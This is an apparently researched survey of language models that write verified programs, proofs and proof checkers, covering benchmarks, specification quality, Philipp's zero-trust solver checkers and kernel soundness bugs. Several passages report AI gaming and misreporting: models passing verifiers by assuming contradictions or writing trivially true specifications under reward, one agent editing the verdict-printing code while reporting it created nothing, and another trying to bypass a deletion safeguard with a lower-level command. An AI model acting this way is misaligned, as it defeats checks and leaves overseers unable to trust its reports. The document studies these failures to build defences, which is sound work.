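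EquiVM's agents had a lot of this kind of help. They were instructed to use existing proofs as examples, and they had a library of 49,000 lines of Lean, developed using 26 smaller contracts. The library has a lemma for each EVM instruction and ready-made proofs for code that Solidity compilers produce in every contract. It cut one early proof from 2,390 lines to 493. Nobody tested how the agents would do without it.

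One repair to Safe's proof gives a rough idea of how much an old proof helps when the bytecode changes a lot. The researchers compiled the same source code through the Solidity compiler's other pipeline, which produces very different bytecode. The first proof had taken the agent 18 hours and 2 prompts. With that complete proof to work from, the agent still needed 11 hours and 14 prompts for the new version, which saved about 40% of the time. Old proofs saved at least 90% when the bytecode kept its structure.

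## Language models that write programs together with their proofs

EquiVM's agents started from finished bytecode, whereas in verified code generation a language model receives only a specification and writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. This resembles certifying compilation, with the specification as the source, the program as the output and the proof as the certificate.

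Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, define the task in terms of three objects:

- a specification, which consists of a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q that relates inputs to outputs;
- a program;
- a certificate, from which a verifier can establish that the program meets the specification.

The verifier must establish the following:

for every input x: if P(x) holds, the program terminates on x and returns a y for which Q(x, y) holds.

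The form of the certificate depends on the verifier. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, the certificate consists of annotations in the program, such as loop invariants. The verifier generates formulas from the annotated program and passes them to an SMT solver, so a bug in the verifier or the solver could cause an incorrect program to be accepted. In Lean or Rocq, the certificate is a proof that the proof assistant's kernel checks.

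### Linear search and its invariant

Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number x in an array a, or to return the array's length if x does not occur. In Dafny, a model might answer:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures 0 <= r <= a.Length
  ensures r < a.Length ==> a[r] == x
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> a[k] != x
{
  r := 0;
  while r < a.Length && a[r] != x
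    invariant 0 <= r <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> a[k] != x
    decreases a.Length - r
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

The three "ensures" lines are the postcondition, which comes with the task. There is no precondition. The model writes everything from the opening brace on. The two invariants and the "decreases" line are the certificate, and they have no effect when the program runs.

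With n for the length of the array, the verifier has to prove four things about the loop:

| Check | Assumed | To prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | r = 0 | 0 ≤ r ≤ n, and x is not among the first r elements |
| One pass | both invariants, r < n and a[r] ≠ x | both invariants with r + 1 in place of r |
| End of the loop | both invariants, and r ≥ n or a[r] = x | the postcondition |
| Termination | both invariants and r < n | n - r gets smaller and never falls below 0 |

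The second invariant is true at the start because no elements come before position 0. Each pass preserves it because x is not among the first r elements, by the invariant before the pass, and is not at position r, where the loop would have stopped. When the loop ends, either r = n or a[r] = x, and the invariant guarantees that x does not occur before position r. The verifier also checks that the program never reads outside the array, which follows from the first invariant and the test r < n.

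If the model leaves out the second invariant, the program is still correct, but Dafny rejects it. The verifier uses only what the invariants state about earlier passes, so it cannot rule out that the loop reached r = 5 even though x was at position 2. If the model starts the search at r = 1 by mistake, the first check fails for a non-empty array because a[0] might equal x.

In Lean, the usual solution is a recursive function on lists:

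```
def find (x : Int) : List Int → Nat
  | []      => 0
  | y :: ys => if y = x then 0 else find x ys + 1
```

The specification becomes a theorem about this function, and the proof is by induction on the list. For the empty list, the result 0 equals the length. For a list that starts with y, the result is 0 if y = x. Otherwise, the function searches the rest of the list and adds 1. By the induction hypothesis, that search returns the first position of x in the rest. Since y is not x, adding 1 gives the first position in the whole list. The induction hypothesis takes the place of a loop invariant, but the model still has to write the proof steps or find tactics, Lean's automatic procedures, that produce them.

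### How models find the program and the proof

The simplest method is to generate an answer, run the verifier and give the model the error messages. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, apply it to programs with loops and changeable variables. Their system works inside Lean but first sends the verification conditions to an SMT solver, and the model proves in Lean whatever the solver cannot. For example, GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. It found the invariant

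15·acc = i·(2i - 1)·(2i + 1)·(12i² - 7),

where acc is the sum after i passes. After two passes, acc is 1 + 81 = 82, and both sides are 1,230. The specification gives the total in a different form, and showing that the two formulas agree took another 82 lines of Lean.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, with 16 independent attempts of up to 32 rounds each. This figure includes tasks for which the system proved that no program could meet the specification. Gloeckle and colleagues also gave each unproved condition to a separate agent, which helped Gemini 3 Pro slightly but lowered Opus 4.5's score to 66.7%. WybeCoder verified heapsort but made only partial progress on a recursive quicksort.

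Hierarchical proof search splits a hard theorem into lemmas before trying to prove it. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model with 8 billion parameters to do both the splitting and the proving. The model receives a finished program and writes only the proof. For each set of lemmas it proposes, Lean checks that they imply the theorem, and a random tester looks for counterexamples to each lemma. The system also counts operators to measure whether the lemmas are simpler than the theorem. In one example, a theorem with 18 operators became two lemmas with 7 and 8.

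Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, compared with 23.8% for the best other system. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most of the other systems wrote 128 independent proofs per task, while Goedel-Code-Prover could revise its lemmas and proofs many times. A test on VERINA shows more clearly that dividing tasks into lemmas helps. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the tasks directly, but 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro divided them first.

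A third method plans the program and the proof together, because the choice of program can make the proof much harder. Li and colleagues illustrate this in *P³* with the maximum of a non-empty list. One program compares the first element with the maximum of the rest, and its proof is a direct induction. Another goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. For the list 3, 8, 5, that number is 3, then 8, then 8. Each step starts from the number kept so far, so the proof needs a more general lemma that covers any starting value. If a model writes this second program before planning the proof, the need for the lemma becomes clear only when the proof fails.

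P³ has the model sketch several programs with their proofs and choose the pair that looks easiest to complete. With four models on three benchmarks, it solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two ordinary agents. An agent that planned only the program solved 3.3 to 8.3 points fewer than P³, so most of the benefit seems to come from also planning the proof.

The fourth method uses the verifier's results to train the model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run with Dafny. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and received a reward for those that verified, with partial credit for those that only compiled. Before training, its average reward on the validation tasks was 0.022, so almost none of its answers received any reward. The model then improved quickly over about 200,000 verifier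 calls, but the paper warns that a higher reward does not necessarily mean progress on the original tasks.

Li and colleagues measured how much Goedel-Code-Prover gained from reinforcement learning that rewarded good lemmas instead of finished proofs. On VERINA, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 29.1% with one attempt and from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32. Most of the system's performance came from its search and from training on examples that larger models had written.

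### Scores on four benchmarks

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, such as red-black trees and maximum flow, with matching specifications for Dafny, Verus and Lean. VERINA's 189 tasks are mostly introductory exercises, and CLEVER's 161 problems are adapted from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) has 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications and proofs for Verus.

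These are the newest and best scores, apart from one that a company reported without enough detail to examine:

| Benchmark | The model receives | Solved | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoVeri, Dafny | specification | 42.9% | GPT-5.3 Codex | July 2026 |
| AlgoVeri, Verus | specification | 24.7% | Gemini 3 Flash | July 2026 |
| AlgoVeri, Lean | specification | 48.1% | P³ with Claude Opus 4.7 | August 2026 |
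| AlgoVeri, Lean | specification and program | 62.3% | Goedel-Code-Prover | March 2026 |
| VERINA | specification | 77.2% | P³ with GPT-5.5 | August 2026 |
| CLEVER, translated for WybeCoder | specification | 62% | WybeCoder | April 2026 |
| CLEVER | specification and program | 54.0% | Goedel-Code-Prover | March 2026 |
| VeriContest | description in English | 6.8% | GPT-5.5, one attempt | May 2026 |
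| VeriContest | specification and program | 13.8% | GPT-5.5, one attempt | May 2026 |
| VeriContest, restated in Lean | specification and program | 100% | Rust-Prover with Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |

The large difference between the last two rows needs explaining. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) work for Asymptotic, which makes Rust-Prover. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* describes their system, which translates each Rust program and its specification into Lean. This turned the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark into 1,325 theorems. An agent then proves each theorem, with no limit on how often it can run Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 and a total of $1,792.

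One of these programs reverses the digits of a number. It keeps the remaining digits in one variable and the reversed digits in another, so for 123 the pairs are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The agent's invariant is that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. The agent found it and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. The benchmark's proof for Verus uses essentially the same invariant, but the agents did not have access to that proof.

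GPT-5.5 had only one attempt per problem and could not respond to error messages, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. The change of verifier seems to matter less. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and it failed on only one. In Lean, most of the theorems didn't need the most expensive models. When the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, it proved 1,146 of the 1,325, and Opus 5.5 proved the rest. The recorded cost fell to $643, although some sessions left no record.

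Still, the company was testing its own product, and the proofs for the test problems had been public since May, so they might have been in the model's training data. Anyone relying on the result also has to trust the translation into Lean. The company ran 105 translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the Rust versions. It found no errors in the restated specifications after testing 658 of them and having an agent review the others, some only by sampling.

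Scores on VERINA also rose quickly. Gloeckle and colleagues give 18% as the best result in the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark. The company Harmonic reported 96.8% the same year, but Gloeckle and colleagues could not examine its solutions. They also point out that some VERINA specifications contain the answer. For example, the specification for counting the numbers below a threshold includes an expression that does this, so a model can copy the expression and prove that it equals itself. WybeCoder's rules therefore require a real loop, and a language model reviews each solution to enforce this.

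A program can also pass the verifier without doing what the task asked. Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny programs passed the verifier on 55.8% of AlgoVeri's tasks, but another language model judged that they also implemented the requested algorithm on only 40.3% of the tasks. Some answers passed only because they assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others were correct but used a simpler algorithm, such as a union-find structure without path compression, the step that makes it fast. The verifier accepted these because the specification did not mention speed.

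### Larger programs

Most of these tasks concern a single function. For P³, Li and colleagues also built a benchmark from 108 open-source libraries, in which several functions must work together. One task models the settings of Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote computers. If a program sets the same option at both low and high priority, a later lookup must return the high-priority value. Proving this requires reasoning jointly about the functions that store and read settings. The best system solved 22.2% of the libraries, with a limit of $30 and three hours per library.

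*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) reports one larger success, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program that simulates a processor with the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V. The agent wrote all the logic as pure functions in Rocq, proved them correct there, and left input and output to ordinary C++ code. It finished in 30 minutes without human help, producing 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which a tool generated 2,848 lines of C++. The program passed 265 tests and did not crash or hang on 98.2 million random inputs.

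The agent also wrote the specifications. For an instruction that jumps to a new address and stores a return address, the agent specified where the program continues, what the return address is, and that memory and all other registers stay the same. Without the last condition, a simulator that jumps correctly but corrupts another register could still be proved correct.

Fang and Xiong gave an agent the same task and 30-minute limit with Dafny, but the agent did not complete the verification. They think Rocq helped because it displays what remains to be proved, while Dafny's solver often ran out of time. They did only one run with each tool. The C++ code for input and output has no proof, and neither does the tool that translates Rocq into C++. A language model also wrote the tests, so the specification and the tests could share a misreading of the RISC-V manual.

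### What a weak specification accepts

When a person supplies the specification, that person can still get it wrong. Suppose a specification for sorting demands only that the result be in ascending order. A program that always returns the empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. Each condition added below rules out one wrong program but leaves another, until the last row:

| The result must | Accepted for the input 3, 1, 1 |
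|---|---|
| be in order | the empty list |
| be in order and have the same length | 0, 0, 0 |
| be in order, have the same length and contain the same values | 1, 3, 3 |
| be in order and contain each value as often as the input does | only 1, 1, 3 |

A precondition can cause the opposite problem. If the precondition limits the list to at most one element, a program that returns its input unchanged passes. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program passes.

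Such mistakes are common even in specifications that experts have reviewed. For VeriContest, Xie and colleagues used a coding agent to write most of the specifications, and people checked them. The team then generated wrong outputs to test whether the specifications rejected them, and found 60 incomplete postconditions. One belonged to a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or -1 twice if the number is missing. Its specification also accepted -9 and -8. Zhao and colleagues cite Harmonic's report of errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications.

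### How well models write specifications

Several methods measure the quality of a specification. CLEVER requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one. This test is strict, but a failure may only mean that the model could not find the proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that the success rate on CLEVER's full task is 0.6%, which is too low to distinguish between models.

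The COINS method tests a specification on individual inputs and outputs. One problem asks for the elements of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on to be sorted while all others stay in place. For 9, 1, 3, 7 the right answer is 7, 1, 3, 9. The model must be able to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts this answer, and should not be able to prove that it accepts 7, 3, 1, 9. If the specification omitted the requirement that the other elements stay in place, the second proof would succeed and reveal the omission.

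The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed all tests for 28% of 164 problems. This figure probably understates its ability. The same model also acted as the prover, and when given experts' specifications, it could complete the proofs for all correct test cases with only 30% of them, so even perfect specifications would have scored poorly. Many of the other failures were errors in Rocq's syntax. VeriContest tests specifications by running them as programs, without proofs, and in May 2026 GPT-5.5 wrote adequate specifications for 57% of the benchmark's problems.

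These tests can miss a gap that none of the wrong outputs exposes. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a list of obligations for each of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and used an SMT solver to check whether the model's specification implies them. For preconditions, the solver checks whether the obligations imply the specification, so that a specification gets no credit for excluding valid inputs.

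### When a model writes its own specification

In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, the model first turned a requirement in English into a specification and then tried to write a program that met it. On average over four models, 71% of the programs passed the verifier, but only about 44% both passed and had a specification that covered the whole requirement. Nearly four in ten verified programs were therefore proved to meet only part of the requirement. Some of their specifications may have been adequate, though, because the automatic comparison gives no credit for a specification it cannot process.

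Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall. Each language has 100 problems:

| Language | Program meets the model's specification | Specification also covers the requirement | Program meets a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 | 87 |
| Java | 90 | 65 | 96 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 | 98 |
| Python | 79 | 76 | 95 |

A C specification also has to state which memory a function may change and which pointers are valid. This may explain the large gap.

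A more complete specification can make the program harder to verify. When Kimi K2.7 had to list the requirements before writing its Rust specifications, the specifications covered 76% of the obligations instead of 70%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Repairing a program with the verifier's messages can help it meet its specification, but can't add a condition that the specification omits. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

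Training can make this worse if a model earns its reward from the verifier alone. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model earned a reward for writing specifications that existing Dafny code met, and it learned to write weak ones that were trivially true. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a remedy in which an audit of the submitted code can override the verifier's result. The audit examines the code instead of the model's reasoning, because penalizing suspicious reasoning may only teach a model to hide it.

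### Whether proofs survive refactoring

Programmers often refactor code, changing its structure but not what it does. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) tests whether existing proofs still work afterwards. Mandiga and Li made 458 refactored versions of VERINA programs, used Lean to confirm that each behaved like the original, and checked the old proof, unchanged, against the new program.

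The table gives the percentage of proofs that survived, for the proofs supplied with VERINA and for two models trained to write proofs:

| Change | Supplied proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Swap operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18 | 55 | 58 |
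| Reverse a condition and its two branches | 67 | 100 | 88 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 22 | 25 |

Moving a function's code into a helper function breaks most proofs about the original function. These proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition, which is now only a call to the helper, so the next step no longer applies.

On programs that had both a model-written proof and a supplied one, the models' proofs survived changes 16 to 20 percentage points more often. But the comparison covered only 21 to 25 short programs without recursion, and VERINA's developers had written the supplied proofs to check the benchmark, not to withstand changes. The models were also small and proved only 14% to 16% of all VERINA tasks in five attempts.

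A broken proof can be easy to repair. When moving code into a helper broke proofs, changing a single identifier fixed 51 of the 54 supplied proofs and 58 of the 85 written by the models. Projects that keep their proofs will routinely need such repairs, but an agent can do most of them, as one did for the Safe contract.

### Whether reviewing the specification is enough

Advocates of verified code generation argue that people cannot read all the code that models now write, but that with a proof they would only have to review the specification. Li and colleagues expect this approach to make generated software much easier to review, trust and combine. The argument is strongest where the specification is far simpler than the program. For example, the two conditions in the last row of the sorting table apply to both heapsort and any faster algorithm, and a reviewer never needs to read the code.

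Critics reply that most software has no formal specification and writing one is the hard part. Yang and colleagues, who developed COINS, say that writing a specification often takes more effort than verifying the program. Experts needed several person-weeks to specify their 164 short functions. For real libraries, the intended behaviour is spread over source code, tests, documentation and habits of use, as Li and colleagues found when they built their benchmark. A specification can also be nearly as complicated as the program. The longest specification in VeriContest has 220 lines, while the longest program has 334. In the VERINA task about counting numbers, the specification contains the program, so reviewing the specification is no easier than reviewing the program.

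The recent results strengthen the critics' case in one respect. If a proof costs about a dollar, as it did for Rust-Prover, the specification becomes the main expense and the main source of error. The 60 faulty postconditions in VeriContest had already passed human review, so reading a specification does not reliably reveal what it leaves out. Testing a specification against deliberately wrong outputs helps, and reviewers could do this routinely.

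Some tasks avoid the problem because a trusted program already exists. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has an agent replace a function in a Lean project with a faster one and prove that the two always give the same result. Agents found verified improvements for 156 of 189 functions from VERINA. As in credible compilation, the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

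## Verified checkers for untrusted solvers, built by AI agents

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus depend on an SMT solver, where a result of "unsatisfiable" means that a program cannot violate its specification. A solver that returns "satisfiable" can supply values that make the formula true, which anyone can check, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to inspect. Random testing has exposed dozens of soundness bugs in solvers, most of them in Z3, which Verus uses.

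A solver bug is a greater risk when a language model is rewarded for every program the verifier accepts, because the model can get rewards by exploiting the bug. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system that accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate. AI agents wrote the certificate checkers and proved them correct. Users no longer have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust whatever the checkers depend on.

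### A refutation with hints

A SAT solver handles the simplest kind of formula, in which every variable is either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and all of them must be true at once. Philipp gives this example:

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
```

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Larger formulas have too many assignments to try, so a certificate instead adds clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy:

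| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | It assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

In step 5, assuming x is false leads to a contradiction, so x must be true. Step 6 reaches a contradiction with no assumptions, so no assignment works.

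The hint lists the clauses to use, in order. Certificates in an older format, DRAT, contain the new clauses but no hints, so the checker must search all the clauses for one that forces a value, and search again after each value it finds. This is easy with four clauses, but some proofs take up several gigabytes, and a checker that searches them quickly is a complicated program. The LRAT format includes hints, so the checker only reads the listed clauses and confirms that each one forces a value or is false. If step 5 had the hint 1, 3, the checker would find clause 3 true instead of false and reject the step, even though x follows from the formula.

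A separate tool can produce the hints instead of the solver. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, extended an existing checker, drat-trim, to do the search once and write out a proof with hints. If drat-trim makes a mistake, the LRAT checker rejects the result.

Both formats also allow some clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) gives the exact condition. The new clause must contain a variable or negated variable, p, that passes a test against every existing clause containing the opposite of p. The test removes the opposite of p from the existing clause and combines what remains with the new clause. The checker must be able to add the result by the method in step 5. For example, if z is a new variable, no clause contains "not z", so there is nothing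 to test and the solver may add the clause z.

### What an SMT certificate adds

An SMT solver treats each statement about numbers or functions as a true-or-false variable and leaves the combinations to a SAT solver. One of Philipp's examples has the three clauses a = b, p(a) and not p(b). To a SAT solver, these are three unrelated variables, and it finds no contradiction. The SMT solver therefore adds a clause that is true because of what the statements mean:

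not (a = b) or not p(a) or p(b)

The certificate must justify this clause, in this case by the rule that equal arguments give equal results. The rest is an ordinary refutation with hints, since the first two clauses force p(b) to be true and the third requires it to be false.

For linear arithmetic, the certificate contains multipliers. Suppose the formula requires x ≥ 3 and 2x ≤ 5. The checker multiplies the first inequality by 2 and the second by 1, and gets the contradiction 2x ≥ 6 and 2x ≤ 5. As with the greatest common divisor, the multipliers may be hard to find but are easy to check. Other steps justify how the solver simplified the formula beforehand, or how it applied a statement about all numbers to a particular one. The format excludes clauses that don't follow from the formula, because they are safe only if the solver can freely change a variable's value, and it can't do that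 when the variable stands for a condition such as x > 0.

The agents extended Z3 to write these certificates. Where Z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a "hole", which the checker always rejects. The checker also confirms that the refutation uses only assumptions from the input. Philipp saw why this matters when he tested Sundance, a new solver. His input stated x = 1 in a temporary section, closed that section, and then stated x = 2. Sundance ignored the section's end and produced a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The LRAT checker accepted the proof, which was valid but refuted the wrong problem.

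### Two checkers for each format

The paper is a preprint, and its only author, Philipp, works for the German security company secunet. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, which no person reviewed. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

For each certificate format, agents first define in Isabelle what a formula means and which steps are valid. They then prove that a certificate can pass only if the claim is true, and Isabelle generates a reference checker from the definitions. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, using a specification that copies the Isabelle definitions line by line. For LRAT, they proved this statement about the Rust checker:

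if the checker accepts an input file, the file contains a formula that no assignment satisfies.

Axon has one verified certificate checker, whereas here a false certificate would have to pass two, except in the format for bit-vectors (fixed-width numbers) and floating-point numbers, which has only the Isabelle checker.

Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or try to cheat, so the system enforces several rules:

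- After review, the specifications are frozen, and software blocks changes by the agents that work from them.
- A manifest lists everything that users must still trust, such as unproved assumptions and the code that reads input files. A tool compares this list with the code.
- Before the system accepts any work, a separate agent repeats all the proofs and tests from a clean start.

Verus relies on Z3, so the proofs of the Rust checkers initially depended on the solver they were meant to check. The agents collected a certificate for every answer Z3 gave during those proofs and ran the checkers on them. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus or Z3, so this check isn't circular. The agents also built a validator for the last step of Verus's translation of programs into formulas, because a certificate for the wrong formula would prove nothing about the program.

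The system also covers answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming where a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy given rules. Researchers have used answer-set programming to search for attacks on security protocols. A solver's answer that no attack exists, or that a defence is the cheapest, is as hard to inspect as an answer of "unsatisfiable".

### Coverage and speed

| Source of the answers | Tried | Certified |
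|---|---|---|
| Z3, called by Verus | 3,726 | 3,726 |
| clingo, an answer-set solver | 16,015 | 15,662 |
| SAT solvers | 206 | 206 |

Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the Z3 certificates, and the bit-vector checker handled the other 16. Of the clingo runs without an accepted proof, 322 used options that the format does not support, and 31 produced no valid proof.

The perfect score for Verus is weak evidence about other programs. The 3,726 formulas came from the three Rust checkers and 17 small examples, nine from Philipp's own tutorial and eight written by an agent, and the format was designed to cover this kind of code.

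Certifying and validating the formulas took 1,345 seconds in total, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus needed to verify the same code. For the answer-set checker alone, certifying and validating took 545 seconds, compared with 75 for Verus. The Rust LRAT checker was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker, on one processor thread, and took 38% as long as lrat-trim on eight. It was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, an older verified checker. But cake_lpr's proof covers its machine code, because its developers compiled it with CakeML. Philipp's checker depends on the ordinary Rust compiler. Philipp ran everything on one laptop that was also doing other work, so the times are approximate.

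### Bugs in solvers and other checkers

Comparing the new checkers with existing software exposed soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers, including Sundance. These are some of the others:

| Software | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check (proof checker) | accepts an empty clause without any hints | "refutes" the clauses (x or y) and (not x or y), although y = true satisfies both |
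| drat-trim (proof checker) | reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so 010 becomes 8 | treats "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false" as a contradiction |
| Z3 (SMT solver) | miscounts the union of a set with itself | finds no set B within {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four elements, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is one |
| clasp (the solver inside clingo) | drops some of the choices a rule allows | reports the cost (1, 2) as optimal, although (1, -2) is possible |

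The first bug is much like the one in LEDA's matching checker, which left out a necessary test. It also shows that an unverified checker can accept an empty "proof".

Philipp reported most of the bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both bugs reported to them, and Z3's developers had fixed two of three and closed the third report. These fixes are the best outside confirmation of his results so far. None of the bugs could make his checkers accept a false claim.

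### What the system's own safeguards missed

The validator for Verus depends on a formal definition of Verus's intermediate language. This definition failed four of six reviews, although the validator reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a file that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false proof. The agents fixed this, then compared how the two parts read two million random or altered inputs and found no other differences.

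The reader for bit-vector formulas has no second version to compare it with. Reviewers made 18 deliberate changes to it, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of these could have made the checker accept a false claim, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

Philipp also tried to have agents attack the system, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. By then, one had already changed the code that prints the checker's verdict, while its report stated that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed list of planted defects:

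| Planted defect | Number | Missed at first | Missed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False LRAT proof | 5 | 0 | – |
| Error between program and formulas | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict in the output | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers and the validator stopped every attack aimed at them. The failures were in the ordinary software around them. For example, the protection for frozen specifications blocked editing tools but not shell commands. The code that prints the verdict was not covered by the proof, so the program could print "verified" even when a correct checker had rejected the certificate.

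The last column is weak evidence, because the agents wrote the repairs for exactly these defects. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could disable them. Even a cooperative agent, when blocked from deleting a leftover branch of the code, tried to get around the safeguard with a lower-level command. A separate permission check stopped it.

Some sabotage would pass every automatic test. The LRAT specification requires only soundness, so a checker that secretly rejects certain valid certificates would still meet it. Only someone who reads the specification would notice that it allows this.

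### Passing a verifier without a proof

Language models have gamed verifiers. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified Rust code, in which the model learned to assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe. Philipp cannot tell from his data whether his agents' errors were cheating or honest mistakes, and his rules treat both the same way.

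A faulty tool between the model and the proof assistant can have the same effect. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an interface to Lean that accepted some incorrect proofs because it did not pass every part to the kernel. The interface's developers changed it to check the whole proof after each step, and NanoProof also checks every finished proof directly in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports a bug in older versions of Lean itself that let an automatic search report success for a theorem the kernel had never properly checked.

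*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using a version of Lean with known bugs fixed, listing the axioms behind each theorem, and applying the strictest checks when the result is a training reward. The Lean community has also released comparator, a tool that accepts only a conservative set of axioms. It would reject EquiVM's proofs, which rely on compiled code. These measures don't help if the specification is too weak to be useful.

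### Bugs in the kernels

All of these rules depend on the kernel being correct. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

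The disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel checked certain type definitions. If a definition had an unused parameter, the kernel could drop the corresponding argument without checking it, so an invalid expression went unnoticed. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, also accepted the disproof. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did check the expression, but the expression also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Lean's release notes (2026) warn that the bug also worked against comparator.

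This was one of several such discoveries. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) fixed it on 22 July, and it did not affect comparator. In August, Lean's developers (2026) fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of "false". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three. Nanoda also accepted the false proof for one of them. Another depended on a memory counter overflowing, which required at least 18 GB of free memory.

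Rocq had similar problems. It sorts types into levels, called universes, to prevent paradoxes that arise when a type can contain itself. A programmer can turn off the universe check for part of a file. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes how the kernel then left the check off for the rest of the file while reporting that it was on. This allowed a proof of "false" that used no axioms, so listing the proof's axioms would not have exposed the problem. No fix was available when the entry appeared. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes a flaw in the test that every recursive function terminates, which let users prove that a number equals its own successor.

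In Isabelle's December 2025 release, the build tool's default settings accepted proofs containing "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a skipped proof, as Makarius (2026) explains in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*. Philipp used the corrected version.

An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger most of these kernel bugs. According to Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026), the bugs in the three OpenAI reports required deliberately constructed inputs and matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. Monniaux and Boulmé's similar argument about Rocq is still reassuring for CompCert, which people wrote, but less so for proofs by a model rewarded whenever the kernel accepts one, because training could lead the model to such a bug without anyone intending it.

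### Where the checking stops

A checker for the kernel would itself need checking, so users eventually have to trust something. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) objects that an independent proof checker is also a large amount of code. He prefers proofs that sceptical readers can follow without relying on a computer. That works for mathematicians who want to understand a theorem, but it is hardly practical for the 44,653 lines of Isabelle that Philipp's agents wrote.

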